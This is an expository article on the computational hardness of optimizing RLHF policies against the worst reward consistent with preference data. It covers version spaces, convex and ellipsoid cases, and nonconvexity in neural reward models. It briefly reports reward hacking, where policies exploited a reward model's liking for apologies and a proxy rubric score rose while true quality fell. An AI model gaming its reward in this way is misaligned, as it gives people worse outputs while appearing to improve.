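# The Computational Hardness of Optimizing Against the Worst Reward Consistent with Preference Data

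## What does it mean to optimize against the worst reward that fits the data?

Optimizing against the worst reward consistent with preference data is a cautious way to train an AI system from human judgements. Companies that build chatbots commonly show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, fit a scoring function to the choices, and then train the system to give answers that score highly. But many scoring functions fit the choices almost equally well and disagree about answers that nobody compared. A cautious learner keeps all of these functions and judges each candidate behaviour by the one that scores it lowest. Statisticians can prove good guarantees for this rule, but when the scoring functions are as flexible as neural networks, nobody knows an efficient way to find the function that scores a behaviour lowest.

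### From comparisons to a reward function

The setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train ChatGPT. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a data set of such judgements. The prompt was a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator chose the second answer.

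To turn such records into something a computer can maximize, researchers assume a reward function r(x, y), a number for how good response y is as a reply to prompt x. They also assume that people choose between two responses with probabilities that depend only on the difference in reward. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

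Two options with equal rewards are each chosen half the time. An option whose reward is higher by 0.85 is chosen about 70 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 about 88 per cent.

The learner first chooses a reward class, the set of reward functions it will consider, such as all linear functions of some features or all networks of one architecture. For each member r of the class, the log-likelihood L(r) is the sum, over the recorded comparisons, of the logarithm of the probability that r gives to the person's choice. The maximum-likelihood reward, written r̂, is the member with the highest L. For language models, Liu and colleagues describe the common construction, in which engineers replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, then train the result on batches of comparisons.

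However many comparisons a learner has, preference data can show it that one response is better than another, but not how good either is on its own. Adding to the reward any amount c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response leaves every difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) unchanged, and therefore L as well. But it changes the average reward of any given behaviour by the average of c(x), as Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*.

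### The trouble with trusting one fitted reward

A policy, such as a language model, assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The simplest way to use r̂ is to treat it as the true reward and look for the policy with the highest average r̂.

Maximizing r̂ can go wrong even when r̂ fits the comparisons very well. The fitted reward overrates some responses and underrates others, and its errors are typically small where comparisons are plentiful and large where there are none. Maximization shifts probability towards the overrated responses, and the largest overratings tend to be among the responses furthest from the data. Stronger optimization therefore concentrates the output more on responses whose scores are guesses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift from the responses people labelled to those that optimization produces, on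 which nobody has checked the reward's predictions.

A held-out test set of comparisons does not reveal the problem, because its pairs come from the old distribution. In ordinary classification, the average error on held-out examples is a good estimate of any fixed classifier's error. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, contrast this with evaluating a policy from data that a different policy produced, where the estimate is reliable only if the data cover what the new policy does.

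*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Training pushed the policy towards apologies until the optimization collapsed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked a similar failure on medical questions, using a proxy score that the policy was trained to raise and a separate "gold" score that stood in for real quality. Both rose at first, but the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around training step 240 and then began to fall, while the proxy kept climbing to 72 per cent. By step 600 the policy was worse than it had been at step 240. The proxy was a grading rubric rather than a reward fitted to comparisons, but Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with fitted rewards in 2022.

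More data does not always fix this either. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) constructed a problem with only four possible actions in which the policy that trusts r̂ falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, for every sample size above one. On the same problem, the shortfall of a policy that penalizes poorly covered actions shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This single constructed problem does not show how often trusting r̂ fails in practice.

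### The version space and the max-min objective

The cautious alternative replaces the single function r̂ with a set, the version space:

V = { r in the reward class : L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ }

The slack ζ is the amount by which a reward's log-likelihood may fall below the maximum before the learner discards it. With zero slack, the learner keeps only the best-fitting rewards, while with a large slack it also keeps rewards that the comparisons are evidence against.

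Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm called FREEHAND on this set. Their setting is somewhat wider than chat. People compare trajectories, which are whole sequences of situations and actions, and a prompt with its response is a short trajectory. FREEHAND takes the comparisons, a slack and a reference distribution μ over trajectories. It computes r̂, it forms V, and it returns the policy π that solves

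max over π of min over r in V of [ J(π; r) − J(μ; r) ]

Here J(π; r) is the average reward, according to r, of the trajectories that π produces, and J(μ; r) is the same average over the reference. Once r̂ is computed, forming V takes no further computation, because the inequality defines the set without listing its members, but the last line is computationally demanding.

The reference term is needed because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. Without it, the minimum could fall because some r in V lowers every reward by the same amount, which has no bearing on the policy. Zhu and colleagues, who study linear rewards, give an example with two responses to one prompt, in which the uncertainty about either response alone can be arbitrarily large but the uncertainty about the difference between them stays bounded. Zhan and colleagues recommend setting μ to the distribution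 that produced one side of the recorded pairs.

Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for this cautious approach, assuming that the true reward belongs to the reward class, rewards are bounded, and people choose according to the preference model. For a suitable slack, with high probability FREEHAND's policy falls short of any target policy by at most an amount proportional to K/√N, up to factors for the richness of the reward class and the shape of the preference curve. Here N is the number of comparisons, and K measures how poorly the data cover the target. The proof relies on the true reward lying in V with high probability, which makes the inner minimum a lower bound on the policy's real advantage over the reference. Judging policies by such a lower bound is called pessimism.

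The same paper states, right after presenting the algorithm, that the algorithm's last line "is computationally hard in general". For practical use, it suggests turning the constraint r ∈ V into a penalty.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. People compared A with B 100 times and chose A 70 times. Nobody compared C with either. Only differences between rewards matter, so we can set B's reward to 0. We also assume that every reward is between -2 and 2.

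The log-likelihood depends only on the gap g between A and B:

L(g) = 70 log σ(g) + 30 log σ(−g)

L(g) peaks where σ(g) = 0.7, which is at g = log(7/3), about 0.85, with a value of about −61.1. A slack of 2 allows every gap with L(g) of at least −63.1, which means gaps from about 0.42 to about 1.30, or a 60 to 79 per cent chance that A beats B. A slack of 1.92 would give the textbook 95 per cent confidence interval for a single unknown, so 2 is an ordinary amount of caution. C's reward does not appear in L, so it can be anything from −2 to 2.

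The fitted reward model still has to output a number for C. Every number fits the comparisons equally well, so the output depends on how the model extrapolates from A and B. Suppose the output is 1.5.

| Response | Fitted reward | Range in the version space | Worst case relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.30 | 0.42 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.5 | −2 to 2 | −2 |

The trusting learner picks C on the strength of a number that no comparison supports. The cautious learner picks A.

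If A is worth 0.85 and C is really worth 1.5, the cautious learner loses 0.65 by choosing A, and more comparisons of A with B will never change its choice. This loss is consistent with the theorem. With B as the reference, K equals 1 for the policy that always answers A, so the learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as that policy once it has enough comparisons. The theorem gives no such guarantee for the policy that always answers C, because K is infinite.

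### A search inside a search

The objective contains two optimization problems. The inner minimization fixes the policy and finds the reward in V under which that policy does worst relative to the reference. The outer maximization is over policies, and it requires solving the inner problem for each candidate policy.

In the table, the same reward (A at 0.42, C at −2) is the worst for every policy, so a single inner minimization would be enough. This happens because the table measures every policy against B. Suppose the reference is instead an even mixture of A and B, which matches how often each appears in the comparisons. A policy that answers A with probability p and C with probability q then has the value (p − ½)g + qc, where g is the gap between A's and B's rewards and c is C's reward. The worst gap is 0.42, the low end of its range, when p is above one half, and 1.30, the high end, when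 p is below one half. Always answering A is still the best policy, with a worst case of 0.21, but the learner could not have found one bad reward at the start and trained against it throughout.

Errors in the inner search are also unsafe, because they make a policy look better than its worst case. If the search stops early, it may find a reward that is bad for the policy but not the worst one, so the resulting value is too high and is no longer a lower bound. For example, if the search starts from the fitted reward and never moves, it gives C a value of 1.5, and the cautious learner picks C just as the trusting one did.

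The three-response case is small enough to solve by hand. With a neural reward model, the unknowns of the inner problem are the network's weights, which can number in the billions. The scores of A, B and C can also no longer be set independently, because changing a weight to lower the score of C generally changes the scores of A and B, and with them the fit to the data. The unknowns of the outer problem are the weights of a second large network. When the learner does not know how its environment behaves, Zhan and colleagues also minimize over models of the environment. Text generation does not need this step, since the next situation is just the text so far with one more piece added.

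### What "intractable" can mean

Researchers often call this objective intractable, but they use the word for claims of very different strength. Distinguishing these claims takes a few terms from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube. This is the usual rough test of efficiency. Trying every combination of yes-or-no choices fails this test, because 100 choices already give about 10³⁰ combinations.

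NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time when given the right evidence. The inner minimization becomes such a problem when we ask whether V contains a reward under which a given policy scores below some number. The evidence is the weights of such a reward. If the list of prompts and responses is of manageable length, a computer can check the weights quickly by computing L, comparing it with the threshold, and computing the policy's score. Finding those weights, however, may take very long.

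A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Researchers usually prove this by translating a known NP-hard problem into the new one, so that a fast method for the new problem would also solve the old one quickly. No polynomial-time method can then solve every case unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971, as Maier (2026) notes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture on 23 November 2026. This conjecture is an algebraic analogue that complexity theorists had regarded as a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s, but P versus NP itself remains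 open.

Finding the best fit for a neural network can be very hard in the worst case, but ordinary training works well enough in practice. Theorists allow for this by assuming a training oracle, a subroutine that returns the best-fitting member of a class for any data set. They then count how many times an algorithm calls the oracle and how much other work it does. Computing r̂ takes exactly one call. The inner minimization is not itself an oracle call, because it must find a reward that makes one policy look bad while still fitting the data acceptably, and the oracle returns only the reward that fits best.

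In its weakest sense, "intractable" means that the answer has no closed form, that is, no explicit formula that gives it without a search. This need not matter much. The limits 0.42 and 1.30 in the example come from an equation with no convenient formula for its solution, but a computer can find them to ten digits by halving an interval a few dozen times.

A stronger claim is that nobody currently knows an efficient method. That claim would become false if someone found one.

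The strongest kind of hardness result is a proof that no efficient method exists. In practice, this is nearly always a proof that the problem is NP-hard for a precisely stated class of rewards and policies, which rules out an efficient method only if P and NP are different. Such a proof is about the hardest cases, and the cases that arise in real training could be easier.

Researchers who call the max-min objective hard seldom specify whether they mean that no efficient method is known or that none can exist. Zhan and colleagues remark that the last step is computationally hard but give no proof. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, restate the same objective and call it intractable with general function approximation, meaning reward classes without special structure, including neural networks. They don't give a hardness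 theorem either. Zhu and colleagues are more guarded. Their pessimistic algorithm relies on a formula that holds for linear rewards, and they write that it "may not be directly implementable" when the reward is a neural network, because such a formula is missing. The other two statements are most naturally read as reports that nobody has an efficient method, and neither gives a reason to think that one is impossible.

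## When can the worst reward be computed exactly?

For several reward classes, an algorithm can quickly find the worst reward in the version space to any desired precision. In each case, a property of the class makes the search easy.

### A class short enough to list

Suppose the reward class has only 1,000 members, such as scoring rules that a committee wrote. A computer can evaluate the log-likelihood L for each rule, discard those more than ζ below the best, and compute the policy's value relative to the reference under each remaining rule. The lowest of these values is the answer to the inner minimization. This works for rules of any form, including decision trees, lookup tables, and neural networks with fixed weights.

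Enumeration becomes impractical when the list must approximate a class of rewards with adjustable parameters. Ten candidate values for each of 20 parameters give 10²⁰ combinations.

### Linear rewards

A linear reward has the form r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers, called features, that describe the response, and θ is a list of d unknown weights. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. In work on language models, such as *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024), the features usually come from a trained network with its last layer removed.

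Each comparison affects L only through the vector zᵢ, the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one:

L(θ) = Σᵢ log σ(θ · zᵢ)

The function log σ is concave, and it stays concave when its input is a linear function of θ. L is a sum of such functions, so it is concave too: its value halfway between two weight vectors is at least the average of its values at those vectors. If two weight vectors both reach the threshold L(θ̂) − ζ, where θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, then so does every point on the line segment between them. The version space is therefore convex.

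The quantity to minimize is the policy's value relative to the reference, θ · u, where u is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the reference's responses. This quantity is linear in θ. Minimizing a linear function over a convex set is a convex problem, so a downhill search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not also a global minimum. Standard software solves such problems in polynomial time. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, one evaluation of L takes about 400 million multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in well under a second.

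Emmenegger, Mutný and Krause (2023), in *Likelihood Ratio Confidence Sets for Sequential Decision Making*, solved problems of this kind with off-the-shelf convex optimization tools. They worked on bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and observes a noisy payoff. Bandit algorithms usually look for the most favourable parameters in the set, not the least favourable, but the same program can find both because the largest value of θ · u is the negative of the smallest value of θ · (−u).

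There is still no formula for the answer. At the worst θ, the vector u has to be a positive multiple of the gradient of L:

u = ν Σᵢ σ(−θ · zᵢ) zᵢ, for some ν > 0

The unknown θ appears inside a separate exponential for every comparison, so it cannot be isolated algebraically. This makes the problem intractable only in the weak sense that it has no closed-form solution.

The comparisons may also leave some direction in feature space unconstrained. The minimum over that direction would then be minus infinity, unless the learner limits the size of θ. Zhu and colleagues assume a bound B on its length. The vectors within this bound form a convex ball, and the intersection of two convex sets is convex, so the problem stays easy.

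A confidence set can be non-convex even when rewards are linear. *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) studies bandits with yes-or-no payoffs, whose probabilities follow the same curve σ. Its main algorithm uses linear scores but a non-convex confidence set, and no standard method is guaranteed to solve the resulting search, even approximately. To fix this, the paper uses a slightly larger set, which contains every θ whose log-likelihood is high enough. This set is convex for the reason given above. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) uses the same construction with a tighter threshold. The version space is also defined by a log-likelihood threshold, so with linear rewards it is convex, while other statistically sound sets may not be.

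### An ellipsoid gives a formula

Zhu and colleagues obtain an explicit answer by using a different set. They keep every θ inside an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, centred on the estimate θ̂:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ β²

The radius is β, and the data covariance Σ is the sum of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the comparisons. (Zhu and colleagues divide this sum by the number of comparisons, which only changes the scale of β.) The ellipsoid is thin in feature directions where the compared responses differ a lot, because Σ is large there, and long in directions where they hardly differ.

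To find the worst θ, write θ = θ̂ + δ, so that θ · u = θ̂ · u + δ · u. Only δ · u can vary. Inserting Σ^(1/2) and its inverse leaves the product unchanged:

δ · u = (Σ^(1/2) δ) · (Σ^(−1/2) u)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the product of two vectors is never below minus the product of their lengths. The length of Σ^(1/2) δ is at most β, because θ lies in the ellipsoid. The length of Σ^(−1/2) u is √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u), the length of u in the inverse-covariance norm. Therefore

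lowest value of θ · u = θ̂ · u − β √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u)

The bound is exact, because one point of the ellipsoid reaches it:

θ = θ̂ − β Σ⁻¹u / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u)

The worst case is thus the estimated value minus a penalty for features that the data cover poorly, and the derivation also gives the worst reward itself. After a single inversion of Σ, the inner minimization for each new policy takes one matrix-vector multiplication, with no separate search over rewards.

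If some direction has no data, Σ has no inverse. Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, which makes the penalty in that direction large but finite. They also intersect the ellipsoid with the ball of radius B, but the formula minimizes over the whole ellipsoid. Its value is therefore a valid lower bound on the worst case, though it may be lower than necessary.

### An example with two features

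Suppose θ̂ = (1, 0.5), Σ = diag(100, 4) and β = 1. This covariance would arise if 100 comparisons were between responses that differ by one unit in only the first feature, and four were between responses that differ by one unit in only the second. The reference has features (0, 0), response P has features (1, 0), and response Q has features (0, 2.4).

| Response | Estimated value | Penalty | Worst case | Worst weights |
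|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | √(1²/100) = 0.1 | 0.9 | (0.9, 0.5) |
| Q | 1.2 | √(2.4²/4) = 1.2 | 0 | (1, 0) |

A learner that trusts the estimate picks Q, while a cautious learner picks P by a wide margin. More data can improve Q's worst case, unlike that of the uncompared response C in the earlier example. If the estimate stayed the same and 64 comparisons varied the second feature, Q's penalty would fall to 0.3 and its worst case would equal P's. With more than 64, Q's worst case would be better than P's.

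The two responses have different worst weights, so the single reward used to score a policy that mixes them cannot be the worst for both. A policy that answers Q 2 per cent of the time and P otherwise has a worst case of about 0.903, slightly better than always answering P. The formula applies to mixed policies unchanged, because its input is the policy's average features.

The formula also applies when responses share no features and each has its own parameter. Zhu and colleagues note that Σ then becomes the Laplacian of the comparison graph, a matrix that records how often people compared each pair. Uncertainty adds up along chains of comparisons. If people compared A with B 100 times and B with C 25 times, the penalty on the difference between A and C is √(1/100 + 1/25), or about 0.22 for a radius of 1. If no chain connects two responses, the penalty is infinite unless another bound limits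 it.

### What the formula costs

The ellipsoid approximates the true version space, which is not itself an ellipsoid. Emmenegger and colleagues plot sets built from likelihoods and show that the sets take their shape from the likelihood and can be lopsided or have corners. The ellipsoid's size can be chosen in two ways.

In the earlier example of 100 comparisons of A with B, the exact version space for a slack of 2 contains gaps between A and B from 0.42 to 1.30. The curvature of L at its peak is 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21, and replacing L by a parabola with this curvature gives the range 0.41 to 1.28. This range is close, but it omits the gaps from about 1.28 to 1.30, so the resulting minimum is not a guaranteed lower bound for every policy.

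The safe choice uses the smallest curvature that L can have anywhere in the allowed range. For gaps between −2 and 2, this curvature is about 10.5, and the estimated range for the gap widens to 0.23–1.46. A's worst case relative to B falls from 0.42 to 0.23, although the data have not changed.

Zhu and colleagues choose the safe option, and their radius contains a factor 1/γ, where γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−b) + e^b) and b is the largest size that a reward can have. This factor is about 5 when b is 1 and about 150 when b is 5. Such constants are acceptable in the theory. Zhan and colleagues, who use the exact version space, report that for linear rewards their guarantee recovers the one that Zhu and colleagues proved. But the constants can matter a great deal in practice. Emmenegger and colleagues argue that worst-case constants introduced to get closed forms make confidence sets much larger than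 necessary. In their bandit simulations, their likelihood-based sets lost less reward than every other method with a proof of coverage. Those simulations used numerical payoffs instead of preferences, so they support the argument about set size but don't measure the effect in RLHF.

Researchers still make this exchange. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) replaces a non-convex set with an ellipsoid around the estimate. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), Miao, Ding and colleagues penalize responses by a covariance-scaled distance inside a reward model, and prove that this matches a pessimistic objective there.

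Uncertainty sets with known shapes other than ellipsoids can also give a formula. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) describes a method that builds a separate set for each pair of responses. The only unknown for a pair is the difference in reward, and the set is either a half-line, such as all differences above some number, or the whole line, so the pessimistic objective has a closed form. When people rank several responses at once, the set of differences has more dimensions, and the method uses an iterative algorithm to solve the inner problem approximately.

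### Kernels

Kernel methods extend linear rewards to much richer classes. A kernel k(y, y′) measures how similar two responses are, and the class consists of weighted sums of these similarities and limits of such sums. These functions can be highly nonlinear in y, and describing one may take infinitely many features. But a policy's value is still linear in the unknown reward function, and L is still concave in it.

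The representer theorem reduces the infinite number of unknowns to a finite number. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) gives a short proof. Any function in the class is the sum of a combination of kernels centred on the data points and a remainder orthogonal to those kernels. The remainder doesn't affect the function's values at the data points and only increases the norm that limits the class, so the best fit does not need it. For the worst case, the same argument leaves one unknown per comparison, plus one for the policy.

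Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, applied this to almost exactly the set V, with Bradley–Terry comparisons, a log-likelihood threshold and a norm bound. They looked for the most favourable function and found that the inner problem becomes finite and convex. Adachi, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus*, adapted the approach to votes within a group.

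The ellipsoid formula survives as well. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, who learn from recorded rewards instead of comparisons, write the penalty at a point y as

β λ^(−1/2) √( k(y, y) − k(y)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(y) )

Here K is the table of similarities between data points, k(y) lists the similarities between y and each of them, and λ is a small positive constant. The penalty is greatest when y resembles nothing in the data. With comparisons, similarities between pairs replace similarities between points. The drawback is that K can be very large, since it has a row and a column for every data point. With 100,000 data points, it has ten billion entries.

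### What the easy cases use

Enumeration needs only a short list. The other cases rely on these properties:

- **The policy's value is linear in the unknown parameters.** If it were not, even a convex set could contain many local minima.
- **The set of surviving parameters is convex.** With linear rewards, this follows from the concavity of log σ. Together with a linear value, it is enough for a solver.
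- **The set has a known shape and a known radius.** Only the formula needs this, and an ellipsoid that contains the true set will do.

A neural reward model does not meet the linearity requirement, because its output multiplies weights from different layers. The proof of convexity therefore no longer applies, since it requires the scores inside log σ to be linear in θ. The ellipsoid formula is also no longer justified, because it takes Σ to be the covariance of features that stay fixed as θ varies.

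## What goes wrong in the search when the reward model is a neural network?

A neural network's scores are not linear in its weights, so the version space can be curved, hollow or split into separate pieces, and a search inside it can get stuck at a local minimum. *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) calls the difficulty of finding confidence regions for general reward classes "well-known". This difficulty can arise even in a model with a single weight.

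### A reward model with one weight

Suppose a reward model has a single weight, w, and gives response A a reward w² higher than B's and response C a reward w higher than D's. People compared A with B, but nobody compared C with D. The comparisons limit the gap between A and B to the range 0.81 to 1.21, as about 500 comparisons would with a slack of 2 if people chose A 73 per cent of the time. The version space then consists of two separate intervals for w, [0.9, 1.1] and [−1.1, −0.9].

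The policy always answers C and the reference always answers D, so the policy's relative value is w.

| Weight w | Gap between A and B | Gap between C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a best fit) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| −1 (a best fit) | 1 | −1 |
| −1.1 | 1.21 | −1.1 |

The weights 1 and −1 fit the data equally well, so training may return either. Suppose it returns 1. Gradient descent lowers the value by changing the weights in small steps. It moves w down to 0.9 and stops, because any further step leaves the version space. The search returns a worst case of 0.9, but the true worst case is −1.1. The learner concludes that C is better than D even in the worst case, although the data are equally consistent with D being better.

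Running the search longer would not help, because 0.9 is a local minimum. To reach the other interval, w would have to pass through 0, where the model rates A and B equally and the log-likelihood is about 55 below its maximum.

In this example, searching again from −1 solves the problem. But suppose the model has 30 such weights, each with its own compared and uncompared pair, and the policy's value is the sum of their contributions. The version space then has 2³⁰ pieces, more than a billion, and only one contains the worst reward. A computer could solve this artificial problem by treating each weight separately. That generally isn't possible in a real network, where each weight affects many scores, and even training some small networks is NP-hard.

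### More weights can open a route

If we add a second weight v so that A's reward exceeds B's by w² + v², while C's still exceeds D's by w, the version space becomes a ring with inner radius 0.9 and outer radius 1.1. The ring is not convex, since (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both fit perfectly but their midpoint (0, 0) fits badly. But it is connected, so a search that starts near (1, 0), with v slightly different from zero, can move around the hole and reach the true minimum at (−1.1, 0).

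A search can get stuck even when the version space is connected. If further comparisons cut a section out of the ring, the remaining horseshoe can have a local minimum at each end. A search that reaches one end stops there, even if the minimum at the other end is lower, because it would first have to go uphill to get there.

### Harmless and harmful nonconvexity

Much of the nonconvexity of neural networks does not make the search harder. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, and a point halfway between two of them usually fits the preference data badly, so the set of weights that fit well is far from convex. But reordering the units only produces copies of the same region of weights. Each copy contains the same reward functions, including the worst one, so a search can stay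 within one copy without missing any.

Prompt-dependent shifts in the reward are also harmless, since the reference term cancels them. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) instead removes this ambiguity by allowing only rewards that average zero under a fixed policy.

Nonconvexity is harmful when different functions fit the data equally well but disagree elsewhere, and a local search cannot get from one to the other. In the one-weight model, for example, w and −w give two such functions. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* that the same can happen in a network with two hidden ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero.

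In a small case of their construction, the training data require an output of 1 at the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Two ReLU units can represent either |x₁ + x₂| or |x₁ − x₂|. Both functions fit all four points exactly, but at the new point (1, 1) the first gives 2 and the second gives 0.

No path of perfect fits joins the two functions. A unit can be active on only one of two opposite points, so the two units must be active on different points of each opposite pair. To turn one function into the other, a unit must switch from one point of some pair to the other. As it switches, it is inactive on both points and the other unit is active on only one, so the output at the remaining point is 0 instead of 1. Half the squared error is then at least ½.

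Zhang and colleagues prove the same bound of ½ for a data set on which AdamW and Muon, two widely used training algorithms, lead to solutions in different pieces. The choice of training algorithm can therefore determine which rewards a local search can reach.

### Why successful training is weak evidence

Gradient descent usually trains large networks well, even though that problem is also nonconvex. The inner minimization is harder because it must find one particular good fit, while training can stop at any good fit. In the one-weight model, gradient descent fits the data from every starting point except exactly zero, but it finds the worst reward only from starting points below zero.

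Taking the worst of many good fits can miss the true worst case by a wide margin, even when the version space is convex. Suppose the version space is a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, and the policy's value is one of the coordinates. The lowest value is −1, but a random point in the ball typically has a value within about 0.01 of zero, and the lowest of a million random points is only about −0.05.

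Researchers who study classifiers face the same problem with the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict almost equally well. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes listing the whole set as generally intractable. It also cites a finding that a randomly drawn member may discriminate between groups far more than the least discriminatory member. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) notes that any sample underestimates how much members of the full set disagree.

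The closest existing experiment to the inner minimization comes from image classification. In *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) look for a change to a trained network's weights that alters its prediction on one test image as much as possible, without worsening the fit to the training data by more than a fixed slack. This is the inner minimization with a prediction in place of a policy's value. They enforce the slack with a penalty that they increase step by step.

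When they ran this search repeatedly, it tended to end in models with similar predictions, so they ran a separate search for each class, pushing the prediction towards that class. They describe each result as a local optimum. In a small test problem, separately trained networks never predicted one of the classes for a certain point, although networks that did so could fit the training data well. They attribute this to gradient descent first picking up the input features most strongly correlated with the labels, and then rarely finding solutions that rely on other features.

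Schweighofer and colleagues used uncertainty scores from these targeted searches to tell ordinary images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar image scored higher than an ordinary one about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for a group of separately trained networks. But at this scale they searched only over the last layer. With the earlier layers frozen, the set of good fits is convex, as it is for linear rewards, so the result gives little evidence about searching a whole network.

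### How much good reward models disagree

A failed search would do little harm if all well-fitting reward models agreed about new responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do, using 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. The largest models, with 3 billion weights, averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

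They then used each model to pick the best of 16 new responses. Two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time, at every model size, for both summaries and a chat assistant. Disagreement grew when the researchers trained a policy against one of the models. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more, which suggests that fine-tuning from one starting point reaches only some of the models that fit the data well. But similar accuracy is a looser test than the likelihood threshold that defines the version space, so some of the 25 models might fall outside that space.

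The starting point matters even more across model families. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma language models on the same comparisons with the same training settings. The researchers then used these models to score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma models to words about relationships.

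With 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000. Llama and Gemma models have different architectures, so they share a version space only if the reward class includes both architectures.

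*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.55 between leading reward models, so two models order a random pair of answers the same way about 78 per cent of the time. Their developers did not all use the same data, so the disagreement reflects both differences in their data and differences between models that fit the same data equally well.

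Disagreement also depends on which responses researchers examine. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five preference models and set a disagreement threshold that 10 per cent of ordinary response pairs exceeded. They then trained two language models against each other, one to produce responses that increased the disagreement and the other to reduce it. On new prompts, 33.7 per cent of the resulting pairs exceeded the threshold. The five preference models had learned from separate portions of the data, so they were not fits to one common data set. Still, the result shows that an average over ordinary responses can understate the disagreement over a policy's responses after training has changed them.

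This disagreement can arise without nonconvexity. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, froze a partly trained reward model and trained ten separate final layers on top of it, using about 50,000 comparisons. The ten disagreed substantially about the difference in reward between two responses, so they differed by more than a constant. Each final layer is a linear reward on fixed features, which is the easy case where a solver can find the worst reward. The disagreement must therefore come from directions that the data barely constrain, or from training that ended before the layers converged. Studies of disagreement show how much the search for the worst reward matters, but not how hard it is.

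### Are the good fits connected?

Work on mode connectivity provides evidence about how hard the search is. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) defines mode connectivity as the question of whether a continuous path of low-loss networks joins two independently trained ones. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the low-loss region is exactly the version space.

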